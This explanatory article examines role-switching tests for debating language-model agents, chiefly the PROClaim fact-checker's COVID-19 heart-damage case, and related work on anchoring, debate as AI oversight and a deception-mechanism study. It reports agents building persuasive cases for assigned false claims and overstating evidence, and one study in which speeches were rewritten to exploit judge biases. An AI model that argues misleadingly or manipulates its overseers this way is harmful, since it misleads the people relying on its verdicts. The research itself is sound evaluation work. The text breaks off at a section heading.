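# Role-switching tests: do language-model agents reason from evidence or repeat their first stance?

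## What is a role-switching test meant to find out?

In a role-switching test, a language model argues one side of a claim, then argues the opposite side from the same evidence. A grader, usually another language model, compares the two performances. Researchers use the test to find out whether the model's arguments come from the evidence or only from the position it took first.

*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PROClaim, its courtroom-style fact-checking system. The system told GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to defend the false claim that heart muscle damage is not associated with COVID-19 in hospitalised patients. The model argued that raised troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, turns up in severely ill patients generally, and that studies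 had found heart injury about as often in patients without COVID-19 in the same hospitals. The system then wiped the debate, restored the original 21 documents, and told the same model to attack the claim. The model now argued that troponin was a direct marker of damaged heart cells and that autopsies had settled the matter. It used several of the same sources in both speeches.

Chowdhury and colleagues took this as confirmation that the agent was not just "parroting" its first stance. A less charitable reading of the same two speeches is that the agent would have argued whatever position it was assigned. Which reading is right depends on why the agent argued as it did at first, and there are more than two possible reasons.

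### Agents, debates and evidence

In this setting, an agent is a language model that runs over several turns with a role, instructions and sometimes tools such as a search engine. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, gives a common definition that adds planning and memory. Memory matters most here, and in a debate it is largely the transcript. Before each new speech, the model receives the recent exchange, including its own speeches, as part of its input.

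In a debate, two or more agents argue against each other over several rounds, but researchers agree on little else about what counts as one. Motger and colleagues quote one early definition in which the debaters work towards a common answer, and another in which they counter each other's arguments while a judge guides them to a solution. Role-switching tests fit the second definition, because an agent needs a definite side before a tester can switch it. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which two agents take opposing sides and a third judges. The fact-checking system in *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) uses two teams of four agents, one assigned to argue that the claim is "Real" and the other that it is "Fake".

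*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure. The researchers wrote pairs of statements about little-known technologies, one true and one false, and gave one statement to each debater. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In each of three rounds, they wrote at most 100 words each at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The judge picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

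An agent's assigned stance is the side its prompt tells it to argue. This may have nothing to do with the answer the model would give if simply asked. Carro and colleagues deliberately had one of the two debaters defend a falsehood in every debate. Debate, as a method of supervising AI, is meant to make two opponents expose each other's errors to a judge who knows less than either of them. The accuracy of the study's human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the results were mixed when weaker language models did the judging.

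Many systems also search a collection of documents, such as abstracts of medical papers, and put the relevant passages into the prompt. Motger and colleagues describe the usual purpose of this retrieval as better grounding and factual consistency. In a role-switching test, retrieval also produces an evidence pool, the set of documents that the agents may cite. Experimenters can keep this pool fixed while they switch the agents' sides. If a model argued about a vaccine purely from memory, nobody could say which evidence it was supposed to be following.

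Agents can build different arguments from the same fixed pool of evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates from detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story, and they could interpret its facts differently but not add any. The researchers chose these stories partly because the clues can be read in competing ways. Medical literature is often open to competing readings too, as the troponin speeches show.

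### Anchoring and parroting

Anchoring means giving an earlier answer or figure more weight than the evidence warrants. Liu and colleagues describe it as a tendency to adjust later judgments towards the first information received, and mention legal cases, where an early hypothesis can dominate even after new evidence should have shifted the assessment. Parroting is a cruder failure, in which an agent restates an earlier position or argument without consulting the evidence again. An anchored agent may go back to the studies but discount them. The two kinds of agent can write answers that look identical, including the citations.

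The judge of a debate can also be anchored. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to exploit four biases, including anchoring, and had 369 people each judge one debate. The anchoring version moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an estimated 9.2 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from −2.4 to 20.4, so there may have been no effect. Pooling all four manipulations gave a more certain estimate of 8.6 points. A role-switching test examines the agents who write the speeches, so a good result would not rule out anchoring in the judge.

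Users of debate systems worry about anchored or parroting agents mostly because a long transcript looks like diligence. Someone who checks a health claim this way takes the exchange as a sign that the system has examined the studies from both directions. If the agents are repeating themselves, the fifth round adds no information to the first but still makes the verdict look better supported. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, cite earlier findings that agents do not always revise their stance when they meet a correct counterargument, and that an eloquent agent with the wrong answer can sway the others. They also raise the possibility that debate often helps only because it takes a majority vote among several answers. Chowdhury and colleagues add that people frequently mistake agreement among agents for correctness. In medicine, a system that wrongly refutes a sound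 claim may lead practitioners to dismiss valid guidance.

### Four explanations of what an agent argues

Suppose an agent has argued for three rounds that a certain drug works. There are at least four explanations.

- (a) The agent is stuck on text it wrote earlier. Its first speech is part of the input for its second, and the model continues in the same vein. Something similar appears in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), where eleven language models had to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and getting feedback. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess, when a sequence that could have refuted the guess would have taught them more.

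- (b) A belief from training holds the agent in place. It would argue that the drug works whatever documents it had, because that is what it absorbed in training.

- (c) The agent argues whatever side the prompt assigns. Its speeches then display advocacy skill, the ability to build a plausible case for either side. PROClaim's instructions ask for exactly this: they tell the agent that supports the claim to "interpret evidence favorably".

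- (d) The agent weighs the evidence. The studies favour the drug, and the agent argues accordingly.

A model's prior "belief" in (b) can be defined by its behaviour, as the answer it consistently gives to a neutral question before anyone assigns it a role. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) also defines confirmation bias by behaviour, as a tendency to amplify whatever a prompt presupposes, because it holds that language models lack beliefs in the human sense. "Where did fortune cookies originate?" is a neutral question, but "Which province in China did fortune cookies come from?" presupposes that they came from China, and a model that names a province may only be going along with the question.

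There is good reason to take (b) seriously in debates. The main result of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) is that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. In some debates the models chose their stances, and in others the experimenters assigned them. Comparing the two helps to separate a model's prior belief from its obedience to the prompt. Carro and colleagues were also concerned that, because developers tune these models to be truthful, a debater with the false statement might drift towards its opponent's position and express the same content in different words. They therefore required every speech to follow a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned side.

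Users hope for explanation (d). An agent is evidence-following only if its conclusions change when the relevant evidence changes and stay the same when only the role or the wording changes. Citing studies, as many agents do, is not enough. Wu and colleagues propose a similar standard for good debate, "rationale over assertion", under which agents should change position because an argument is valid, not merely because it is stated confidently or backed by a large majority.

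The four explanations can all be true at once. A model might already believe that the drug works, be assigned to say so, and read studies that agree, and its speeches alone would then reveal very little about which of these produced them. The explanations differ in what would have to change for the agent to argue differently. If (a) is right, deleting its earlier speeches might be enough. Under (b), deleting them would have no effect, and changing the argument would take further training or a claim on which the model has no settled answer. Under (c), a new assignment is enough, while (d) requires different studies. A role-switching test changes the assignment and keeps the studies the same. In PROClaim, it also clears the earlier speeches.

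### Switching as a remedy, and swapping the order of speakers

Researchers also make agents switch sides for reasons that have little to do with diagnosing them. Chowdhury and colleagues contrast their test with two systems from 2025. A fake-news detector by Jin and colleagues switches the debaters' arguments to reduce bias, and a debate method by Zixuan Liu and colleagues switches roles to bring out uncertainty. Switching in the fake-news detector succeeds if the final answer improves, which may well happen even if every agent remains thoroughly biased.

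*Failing to Falsify* reports a similar remedy that involves no debate. Telling the models to consider counterexamples raised their average rate of discovering the hidden rule from 42% to 56%. This gain is useful, but it shows only that the models found the right answer more often. A role-switching test has to support a conclusion about why the agent argued as it did, which is harder.

Swapping the order of the speakers, by contrast, addresses position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) includes a case in which the final verdict changes when two answers trade places. The usual fix is to show the judge both orders. Carro and colleagues turned 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates by swapping the arguments within each round, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had done in debates between expert models before a less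 informed judge. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), the judge reads both orders and the experimenters average the scores. The swap can correct for this bias, but it does not show whether a debater could have argued the other way, because each speech still defends the side it was written for.

### Human forerunners

People argued both sides as an exercise long before language models did. Mitchell, in *Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science*, traces the practice to what Protagoras called *dissoi logoi*, airing several sides of a hard question to stimulate critical thinking. In American college tournaments, students argue for a resolution in half of the preliminary rounds and against it in the other half. Greene and Hicks, in *Debating Conviction*, describe a controversy over this practice that ran from 1954 to 1966. It began when the academies at West Point and Annapolis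 refused to debate that year's national topic, diplomatic recognition of communist China. Richard Murphy objected that a public statement is a public commitment, so nobody should have to argue against a sincere belief. Dennis Day replied that arguing against one's convictions was the best protection against fanaticism. Neither man treated a good speech as evidence of what the speaker believed, and in *Lost convictions* Greene and Hicks describe the practice as separating speech from conviction. Psychologists developed a similar exercise to reduce bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested it in two experiments in *Considering the opposite* (1984), one of them on how people judge new evidence about social issues. As Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) retells it, participants read studies on whether the death penalty lowers murder rates, and those told to be fair and impartial still rated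 the studies on their own side as better. Others were told to examine each study's method while imagining that its results had pointed the opposite way, and their bias disappeared. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later applied the idea to anchoring, and found that experts who listed arguments against a figure they had been shown were less influenced by it.

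## How is the test run and scored?

PROClaim stages a fact-check as a trial. GPT-5-mini starts as Plaintiff Counsel and argues that the claim is true, while DeepSeek-V3.2 starts as Defense Counsel and argues that it is false. The program then swaps their roles, and they argue the case again. A consistency grader compares the two debates, and three more models act as judges and vote on the claim. Chowdhury and colleagues justify the swap with the premise that a capable agent should argue comparably well from either position.

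### The first debate

Before either lawyer speaks, another model, DeepSeek-R1, breaks the claim into the premises that must hold for it to be true. The program then searches a collection of COVID-19 abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical literature, for documents relevant to those premises, including some that favour each side. A model acting as arbiter rates each document from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility, and the program multiplies the two ratings. It admits documents that score above 0.5 and marks those between 0.1 and 0.5 as disputed. For example, a highly relevant paper (0.9) of middling credibility (0.5) scores 0.45, so the program marks it as disputed rather than admitting it automatically.

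Each round begins with more searching. The system asks each lawyer what evidence it needs to strengthen its case or challenge the opposition, and turns the answer into a query. Qwen3-235B, a large model that plays the presiding judge, tightens the query's wording. The search returns up to three documents, and the program discards any whose cosine similarity (a standard measure of how alike two texts are) to a document already in the pool is above 0.8. The lawyer then writes two or three paragraphs, citing sources by number.

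Either lawyer can request an expert witness, played by another large model, Hermes-3-405B. After each round, the lawyers rate their own logic, novelty and rebuttals, and a critic model rates both sides. The debate ends when the self-ratings stop changing, when the presiding judge or the critic finds the matter settled, when searches return nothing new, or after ten rounds. In runs without the role switch, debates averaged 2.88 rounds.

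### The switch and the verdict

After the first debate, the program gives GPT-5-mini the Defense instructions and DeepSeek-V3.2 the Plaintiff instructions. The Defense instructions are as partisan as the Plaintiff's and tell the model to find flaws in the other side's evidence and witnesses. Neither prompt asks the model which side it thinks is right.

The state reset should keep either agent from looking up what it said or borrowing from its opponent. It also restores the exhibits that the arbiter admitted at the start. The agents then hold a new debate, which the published case study limits to two rounds, although the full system averaged 5.47 rounds in total across both debates, which implies about 2.6 for the second.

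Next, the consistency grader reads the arguments from both debates. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, it checks whether an agent can argue the opposing position from identical evidence "without logically contradicting its prior arguments", and gives a score out of 10. They also say that a low score indicates an agent that could not fully adopt its new side, which is a different fault. An agent that keeps returning to its old case is consistent with its earlier speeches, but it would lose points under the second description. The paper is also unclear about which model does the grading. Its list of models names DeepSeek-R1, but the case study names DeepSeek-V3.2, which would mean that one of the debaters graded its own arguments.

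The three judges are DeepSeek-R1, Hermes-3-405B and Qwen3-235B. None of them argues as a lawyer, which the authors present as a safeguard. But all three have other jobs in the trial, as critic, expert witness and presiding judge. Each judge receives the arguments, the evidence and a summary of the role switch. It rates the strength of the evidence, the validity of the arguments and their scientific reliability from 0 to 10, then votes that the claim is supported, not supported or inconclusive. The majority wins, and DeepSeek-R1's vote settles a three-way split.

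An inconclusive verdict counts as support for the claim. The authors justify this by analogy with the presumption of innocence, where whoever wants to refute a claim carries the burden of proof. This rule is odd when the claim is phrased as a denial, because an inconclusive verdict on whether COVID-19 is associated with heart damage would count as support for the claim that the two are not associated.

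### The heart-damage case

That statement is the claim debated in the troponin speeches, and its negative phrasing makes the roles easy to mix up. The Plaintiff argues that heart muscle damage is *not* associated with COVID-19 in hospitalised patients, and the Defense argues that it is. Check-COVID, the collection of news claims that the example comes from, labels the claim false.

As Plaintiff, GPT-5-mini argued that raised troponin is only a sign of severe illness, but its case relied on a small change to the claim. The claim is that heart damage is not "an associated condition" among these patients, whereas GPT-5-mini argued that the evidence does not establish a condition "specific to" them. One study it cited, *Prognostic implications of myocardial injury in patients with and without COVID-19 infection* (2021), shows why the difference matters. At one university hospital, 22% of 186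 patients with confirmed COVID-19 had heart injury, as did 21.5% of 247 patients whose tests had ruled the infection out. The injury was therefore not specific to COVID-19, but more than a fifth of the COVID-19 patients had it, and many people would call that an associated condition.

This ambiguity was already in the seven premises that DeepSeek-R1 had drawn from the claim, so GPT-5-mini did not introduce it. Two of the premises compare COVID-19 patients with other patients, while another is that clinical studies do not report significant heart damage in COVID-19 patients at all. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third without contradiction, which is a large part of why one model could argue both sides of the claim so easily.

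As Defense, DeepSeek-V3.2 relied on autopsies, arguing that they had documented dead heart muscle cells and myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) and that this was "definitive histological proof". It added that patients with raised troponin died more often, needed more life support and stayed longer in hospital. GPT-5-mini requested a cardiologist as an expert witness, but the testimony Hermes-3-405B produced went against GPT-5-mini, concluding that heart damage was an associated condition. In the second round, GPT-5-mini argued that the autopsy findings were heterogeneous, without consistent cell death specific to the virus. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered that raised biomarkers in the blood were direct evidence of injury. The presiding judge ended the debate in the third round.

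After the switch, GPT-5-mini called the autopsies "incontrovertible histological proof". For DeepSeek-V3.2, the case study includes only the grader's description of the switched argument. According to the grader, DeepSeek-V3.2 first treated raised biomarkers as proof of injury, then argued after the switch that they were merely correlative. The same autopsy findings were described as "direct tissue-level corroboration" in the Defense role and "heterogeneous and non-specific" in the Plaintiff role.

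A reader can check these descriptions because GPT-5-mini gave PubMed numbers for two autopsy papers in its second speech as Plaintiff. They are very probably the papers DeepSeek-V3.2 cited as Sources 14 and 15, since both sides used the same findings, according to the grader. In *Cardiac pathology in COVID-19* (2021), Sang, Burkett and colleagues examined fifty patients who had died with the disease at a single centre. They found inflammation or dead cells in the heart muscle of only a few, even though cardiac enzymes were markedly raised. *COVID-19-Associated cardiac pathology at the postmortem evaluation* (2022) pools 50 studies covering 548 hearts. Only nine of the studies, with 64 patients, reported on cell death. Its median prevalence in those studies was 100%, but their results varied widely. The median prevalence of myocarditis was zero.

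Neither description of these papers is quite fair. "Heterogeneous" fits the two papers together, but it omits the review's conclusion that acute and chronic heart disease was highly prevalent among the dead. The Defense's description is worse because it presents the papers as incontrovertible proof of myocarditis, when one found little inflammation and the other concluded that myocarditis was rare. An agent that followed the evidence closely would have dropped myocarditis and argued from cell death, with a warning about the small numbers. The published part of GPT-5-mini's speech after switching roles has no such warning, which is not surprising, since it was instructed to win the case.

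The grader gave GPT-5-mini 9 out of 10, on the grounds that it had emphasised different aspects of the evidence in each role without contradicting itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 8. The grader accepted that DeepSeek-V3.2's conclusions had flipped but judged that its underlying logic, a demand for rigorous causal links, was stable. The overall score was 8.5. The grader reported no direct contradictions but noted that DeepSeek-V3.2 had gone from calling biomarkers "definitive" to calling them "surrogate markers", which looks rather like a contradiction. Chowdhury and colleagues took the case as evidence against parroting, and elsewhere in the paper they also cite it to show that models respond to framing.

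DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B correctly voted that the claim was not supported. Hermes-3-405B voted that it was supported, even though it had testified as the expert witness in the same trial that the evidence did not support the claim.

### From a score to a confidence figure

The consistency score also feeds into the confidence that PROClaim attaches to its verdict. The formula is:

confidence = 0.8 × (share of judges in the majority) + 0.3 × (mean quality score) + role-switch adjustment + self-reflection adjustment

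The mean quality score comes from the judges' ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The role-switch adjustment has three possible values:

- +0.10 if the overall consistency score is 7 or more
- 0 if it is at least 5 but below 7
- −0.05 if it is below 5

The self-reflection adjustment depends on how the winning agent assesses its own performance and can range from −0.15 to +0.30. The program caps the total at 1.

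In the heart-damage case, two of the three judges agreed, so the first term was 0.8 × 2/3, or 0.533. The published ratings for evidence and argument average about 7.2 out of 10, which would add 0.215 and bring the base to 0.748. The score of 8.5 added the bonus of 0.10, for a total of 0.848. The reported confidence was 0.902, so self-reflection would account for the remaining 0.054. This breakdown is approximate because the case study omits the judges' ratings for scientific reliability. If the quality score is a simple average of all three ratings, self-reflection must have added at least 0.025, whatever the missing ratings were.

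Without the role-switch bonus, the confidence would have been 0.802, and with a consistency score below 5 it would have been 0.752. The verdict would have been the same in both cases, because the confidence formula does not affect the vote. The role switch could have changed the verdict only through the summary that the judges read.

Any score from 7 to 10 earns the same bonus, so a passable switch and a perfect one count the same at this stage. The penalty is only half the size of the bonus. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that models have trouble keeping up a persona over long contexts, so the formula should reward success strongly and forgive some drift. This reasoning would make more sense if the agents had to remember the first debate, but the test clears the context before the second one begins.

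The bonus matters most when the judges disagree. If all three agree, the first term is already 0.8, and a mean quality score of 6.7 out of 10 is enough to bring the total to 1. The bonus then adds nothing unless self-reflection has lowered the figure. The authors intended this slack, or "certainty buffer", so that a unanimous verdict could withstand small deductions. When the panel is split, the base score cannot be very high, but the bonus and a favourable self-assessment can raise the final figure to 1, even though the authors say the formula prevents very high confidence in such cases. The heart-damage verdict, for example, reached 0.902 with one judge dissenting.

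To check how well the confidence scores match actual accuracy, the authors tried several weights for the judges' agreement and compared the resulting confidence with how often the system was right. The average gap was 3.4 percentage points with the weight at 0.8 and 18.0 points at 0.6. But 95.76% of the 118 predictions in that comparison were correct, whereas PROClaim's majority vote on the benchmark was correct 81.7% of the time. The higher figure matches what the paper calls the system's "oracle ceiling", the accuracy attainable under favourable conditions. Average confidence in the comparison was about 0.94. If the system is equally confident in ordinary use, it is overconfident by about 12 points, and a flat bonus of 0.10 for arguing both sides smoothly makes that worse.

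### The average scores

Across the experiment, the Plaintiff averaged 7.80 out of 10 for consistency and the Defense 6.22, so both agents scored above their averages in the heart-damage case. If the overall score is the mean of the two, as it was in that case, the average is 7.01, almost exactly the threshold for the bonus. With slightly stricter grading, many debates could lose the bonus, depending on how widely the scores vary.

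Chowdhury and colleagues say the Defense scored lower because it "leaks" reasoning from its earlier role after the switch, which weakens its new arguments. The Defense does not seem to leak this reasoning through open concessions. The researchers found phrases such as "I concede" and "you make a good point" only 0.01 times per 1,000 words from the Defense and 0.03 times from the Plaintiff.

A leak after a state reset is surprising, because if the program really has cleared the first debate, the agent has no earlier speech to leak from. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have had its own view of these claims, from training or from the documents, that showed whichever side it argued. The leak would then be a sign of a prior belief, or even of evidence-following, and the grader would be counting it as a failure to play the assigned role. Another possible explanation is that the reset was incomplete.

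However, the gap between the two averages may have a cause other than leaking. GPT-5-mini always began as Plaintiff and DeepSeek-V3.2 always began as Defense, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its starting role. GPT-5-mini may be better at changing sides, or defending a claim after attacking it may be harder than attacking it after defending it. Having each model start as Plaintiff in half of the debates would separate these explanations without adding debates.

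### Was the evidence really identical?

Chowdhury and colleagues say that the agents argued the opposite position "with identical evidence". In the heart-damage case, the program did restore the evidence pool to the original 21 exhibits at the start of the second debate, but there is good reason to think the pool grew again afterwards.

In the paper's pseudocode, the debate is run again with the roles swapped, and each round includes a search for new documents. In their analysis of how confidence develops, the authors describe the switched agents as dealing with "newly surfaced counter-evidence". They also report that removing the switch shrank the average pool from 67.5 documents to 54.0, and they count this in the switch's favour because the second debate turned up evidence that the first had missed. The added evidence may well improve fact-checking, but it also means that the evidence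 changed between the two debates.

The first debate also went beyond the original 21 exhibits. The search before GPT-5-mini's opening speech added three documents, and the search before DeepSeek-V3.2's reply added three more. By the end of the run, the pool held 124 documents. Restoring the original 21 therefore removed some documents that the agents could use in the first debate, and the new searches then added others.

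Each lawyer asks for documents that would help its own side, so these additions are not neutral. As Plaintiff, GPT-5-mini asked for studies comparing heart injury in critically ill patients with and without COVID-19, but it would have had good reason to ask for something else as Defense. If an agent argues differently after the switch, part of the difference may come from documents it requested because of its new role, and a grader who sees only the speeches cannot tell how much.

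In the heart-damage case, the effect was probably small. GPT-5-mini's switched speech cites nine sources. Eight are numbered between 1 and 21, and the ninth is Source 31, which is offered as further autopsy evidence. If sources are numbered in order of admission, Source 31 cannot have been among the original exhibits, but the speech would have worked almost as well without it. The agent's choices among the documents it already had mattered more. Only three of the nine sources also appear in its original speech, and the switched speech omits the two studies comparing patients with and without COVID-19, which were central to the agent's first case.

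In the second round of the first debate, DeepSeek-V3.2 described a "consistent, graded relationship" between raised biomarkers and worse prognosis "across global cohorts", citing Sources 3, 6 and 16. GPT-5-mini's switched speech uses both phrases about the same relationship and cites the same three sources in the same order. After a complete reset, GPT-5-mini should not have been able to see its opponent's speech.

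Both models may have taken the shared wording from an abstract in the pool, though it would be quite a coincidence for both to attach the same three citations. The published text may also have been edited, since the paper prints GPT-5-mini's opening speech twice with different wording. But if the first debate was still in the context, GPT-5-mini could have passed this part of the test by copying its opponent, without going back to the studies. The exact prompts from the second debate would show whether the first debate was included and which documents each agent was given.

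## Would the test reveal a model that is stuck on its first answer?

If the state reset works, the test would not reveal a model that is stuck on its first answer, because the agent can no longer see its first speech. The reset removes the fault that the role switch is meant to expose. The test may still detect a belief that the model learned in training, but that is a different fault and shows up differently in the results.

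### Effects of order and effects of side

Suppose an agent has argued that a drug works and must now argue that it doesn't. If explanation (a) is right and the agent's earlier text makes it harder to argue the other side, the second case should be weaker while the first transcript stays in its context. The agent would repeat points from its first case or qualify the new one too heavily.

If the cause is a belief from training, as in explanation (b), the agent would argue badly against the drug even after a reset, and just as badly if it had drawn that side first. Its performance would therefore depend on which side it argues, whereas attachment to earlier text would make its performance depend on the order in which it argues the two sides.

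A test with a complete reset between debates cannot detect an effect of order. A language model's weights stay fixed during a debate, so one debate can affect the next only through the text the model receives, and the reset removes any text from the earlier debate. The two debates are therefore independent runs with opposite instructions. Running them in reverse order, or at the same time on separate machines, would change the speeches only through the randomness in how models pick words.

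If the reset worked, Chowdhury and colleagues were right that their agents were not parroting an earlier stance in the second debate, but only trivially, because the agents had no memory of that stance. The test therefore could not show whether an agent clings to a stance it remembers.

Another problem is that the prompt assigned GPT-5-mini its first stance, that heart damage was unconnected with COVID-19. The model never made that judgment itself. If it had kept making the Plaintiff's case after the program made it Defense Counsel, the most obvious conclusion would have been that it was bad at following new instructions.

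### When a model can see its own answer

Models stick to their own answers when they can see them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* with an experiment that can't be run on people, because the subject has to forget its first answer on demand.

In the first turn, a model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters. In the second turn, the model received advice from a fictitious second language model and gave a final answer. It could see its first answer in some versions, while in others "xx" replaced it. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%. Combining these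 variations produced 36 versions of the second turn. The researchers tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on all 36 versions for 2,000 questions. They also tested Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, o1-preview and a small DeepSeek model on fewer questions.

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer 85.0% of the time with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, it never changed its answer. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although this gave the model no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers more than to hidden ones. The DeepSeek model did not follow the advice, which limited what the researchers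 could learn from it.

Three follow-up experiments help explain the effect. The first tested whether the model was merely copying its earlier answer. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and in some runs the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was its own. It was evidently rereading the question, so the effect is closer to anchoring than to copying.

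The second experiment used invented cities and put all 400 latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its mind less often when it could see its first answer (17.2% of the time, against 33.2% when it could not), so having the facts available evidently does not remove the bias. This matters for debates, where the agents can also see their evidence.

In the third, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model. The effect nearly disappeared, with the model changing the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model is driven to stay consistent with itself rather than anchoring on any earlier response.

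The hidden-answer condition works like a state reset. With its first answer hidden and no advice given, the model had no visible choice to favour, and its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. PROClaim's reset should likewise prevent this bias in an agent that would have been stubborn without it.

Leaving out the reset might not produce a good test of anchoring either. PROClaim's prompt gives each agent its role and a block of recent debate history. If that block labels speeches by role, then when GPT-5-mini becomes Defense Counsel in the second debate, its own earlier speeches would appear under the name of its opponent, Plaintiff Counsel. The third follow-up suggests that those speeches would have little influence on it. To test for anchoring, the experimenter would have to present them as the agent's own.

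### Overreaction to criticism

The same models also gave too much weight to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how far an ideal reasoner would adjust its confidence, given its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B reacted to contrary advice 2.58 times as strongly as the ideal reasoner would. Its reaction to supportive advice was about right (1.10 times). When the first answer was visible, contrary advice still had twice the proper effect, even after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing that answer.

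Gemma 3 12B switched to the adviser's answer too readily. An ideal reasoner choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. An adviser who is right 50% of the time is guessing and should have no influence. Yet with such an adviser, the model switched more often than not whenever its confidence was below 0.77. With advisers of 60% and 70% accuracy, the confidence cut-off rose to 0.92 and 0.96 respectively.

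This complicates the switch because, if the first transcript remains visible, the agent can see an opponent arguing for the side it must now take. A model that overreacts to contradiction might then change sides easily, and a grader could mistake this for attention to the evidence. However, the experiment used one-letter answers and advice without reasons, so we don't know how large these effects would be in a debate of several paragraphs.

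An earlier answer can also make a model less likely to give the same answer to a related question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a "Yes" or "No" into the context of 22 open-weight models as their own reply to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, then measured how this changed their answer to a related one. In Qwen3-0.6B, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for every pair of questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did so for only 19% of pairs. Some of these reversals are sensible, since a person who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby.

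In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the first answer pulled the second in the same direction for 12% of pairs when the system prompt told the model to answer as a survey respondent, but for 81% with a helpful-assistant prompt. The content of the questions cannot explain this difference. A role switch also changes the system prompt, so a tester could not assume that the old speeches would pull the agent back towards its old side, even if they were still in its context.

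### Does the agent have a first stance?

The argument so far assumes that an agent in the first debate has a stance to be stuck on. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

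The models could not have been recalling a choice. Every run had produced the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time and nothing could make its secret number differ between runs. It made the choice when it answered the later question. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that number a probability of about 99.9%. When the experimenter let them make their own choice and placed it in the context, they stuck to it in about 99% of cases.

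*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a model can settle on an answer before stating it. In eight runs that ended in a wrong answer, the model settled on it an average of about 19 tokens (words or parts of words) before stating it. This commitment can build up as the model writes, but it depends on the text so far, and a reset deletes that text along with the answer.

A debating agent's "first stance" could therefore be text in the context, which the reset removes, or a standing tendency in the weights, which was there before the debate began. Shkolnikov also warns against treating an objective that a prompt gives to a character as the model's own, and the same caution applies to the side that a prompt gives to a lawyer.

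Asking the agent to explain itself would not show whether it is stuck on its first answer. In the hidden-choice experiment, once a choice was in the context, the models produced reasons to fit it, even though the choice had come from random sampling.

### Anchoring in debating agents

When the transcript stays in view, several studies report something like anchoring. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a simulation of jury deliberation, describes it as a dominant failure mode and warns that the outcome may depend on the initial vote. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) reports that the agent that speaks first wins significantly more often than chance, regardless of its model or side. One proposed explanation is that the opening speech anchors the opponent.

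If the opening speech influences the rest of the debate, a reset doesn't prevent this, because the second debate has its own opening speech. In PROClaim the Plaintiff speaks first, so switching roles also changes the first speaker from GPT-5-mini to DeepSeek-V3.2. This could partly explain any change in how well the two models argue.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tried to separate attachment to a first answer from attachment to an underlying belief. Three copies of a model diagnosed a patient from a list of symptoms, then revised their answers over five rounds. Each saw its own previous answer and that of one neighbour. The researchers described each revision with a simple rule:

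new answer = old answer + α × (neighbour's answer − old answer) + β × (anchor − old answer)

Here an answer is a set of probabilities for the possible diseases, α is the pull of the neighbour and β is the pull of the anchor. In an older model of human opinion, the anchor is the agent's first answer. Pokharel and Dantu let the anchor be any set of probabilities and estimated it from the debates. Only their version allows an agent to become more confident in a diagnosis than any agent was at the start, because in the older model agents only average what they and their neighbours have said. In some runs, agents did become that confident in the correct diagnosis.

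The researchers fitted both versions on some runs of each case and used them to predict another. For Llama-3.1-70B, the hidden-anchor version explained 44% of the variation in how answers changed, while the first-answer version explained 4%. For Qwen3-32B, neither did well (8% and 10%). For gpt-oss-20b, the hidden-anchor version predicted worse than assuming the average change. Only the Llama result gives much support to a hidden anchor, and the agents' first answers in those runs seem to have mattered very little.

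Pokharel and Dantu interpret the hidden anchor as a belief fixed by training. But the agents received the original question, including the symptoms, again in every round, so we would also expect a steady pull towards the right diagnosis if they reread the symptoms and gradually took them more seriously. The held-out runs used the same patients, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

### Stubbornness has more than one setting

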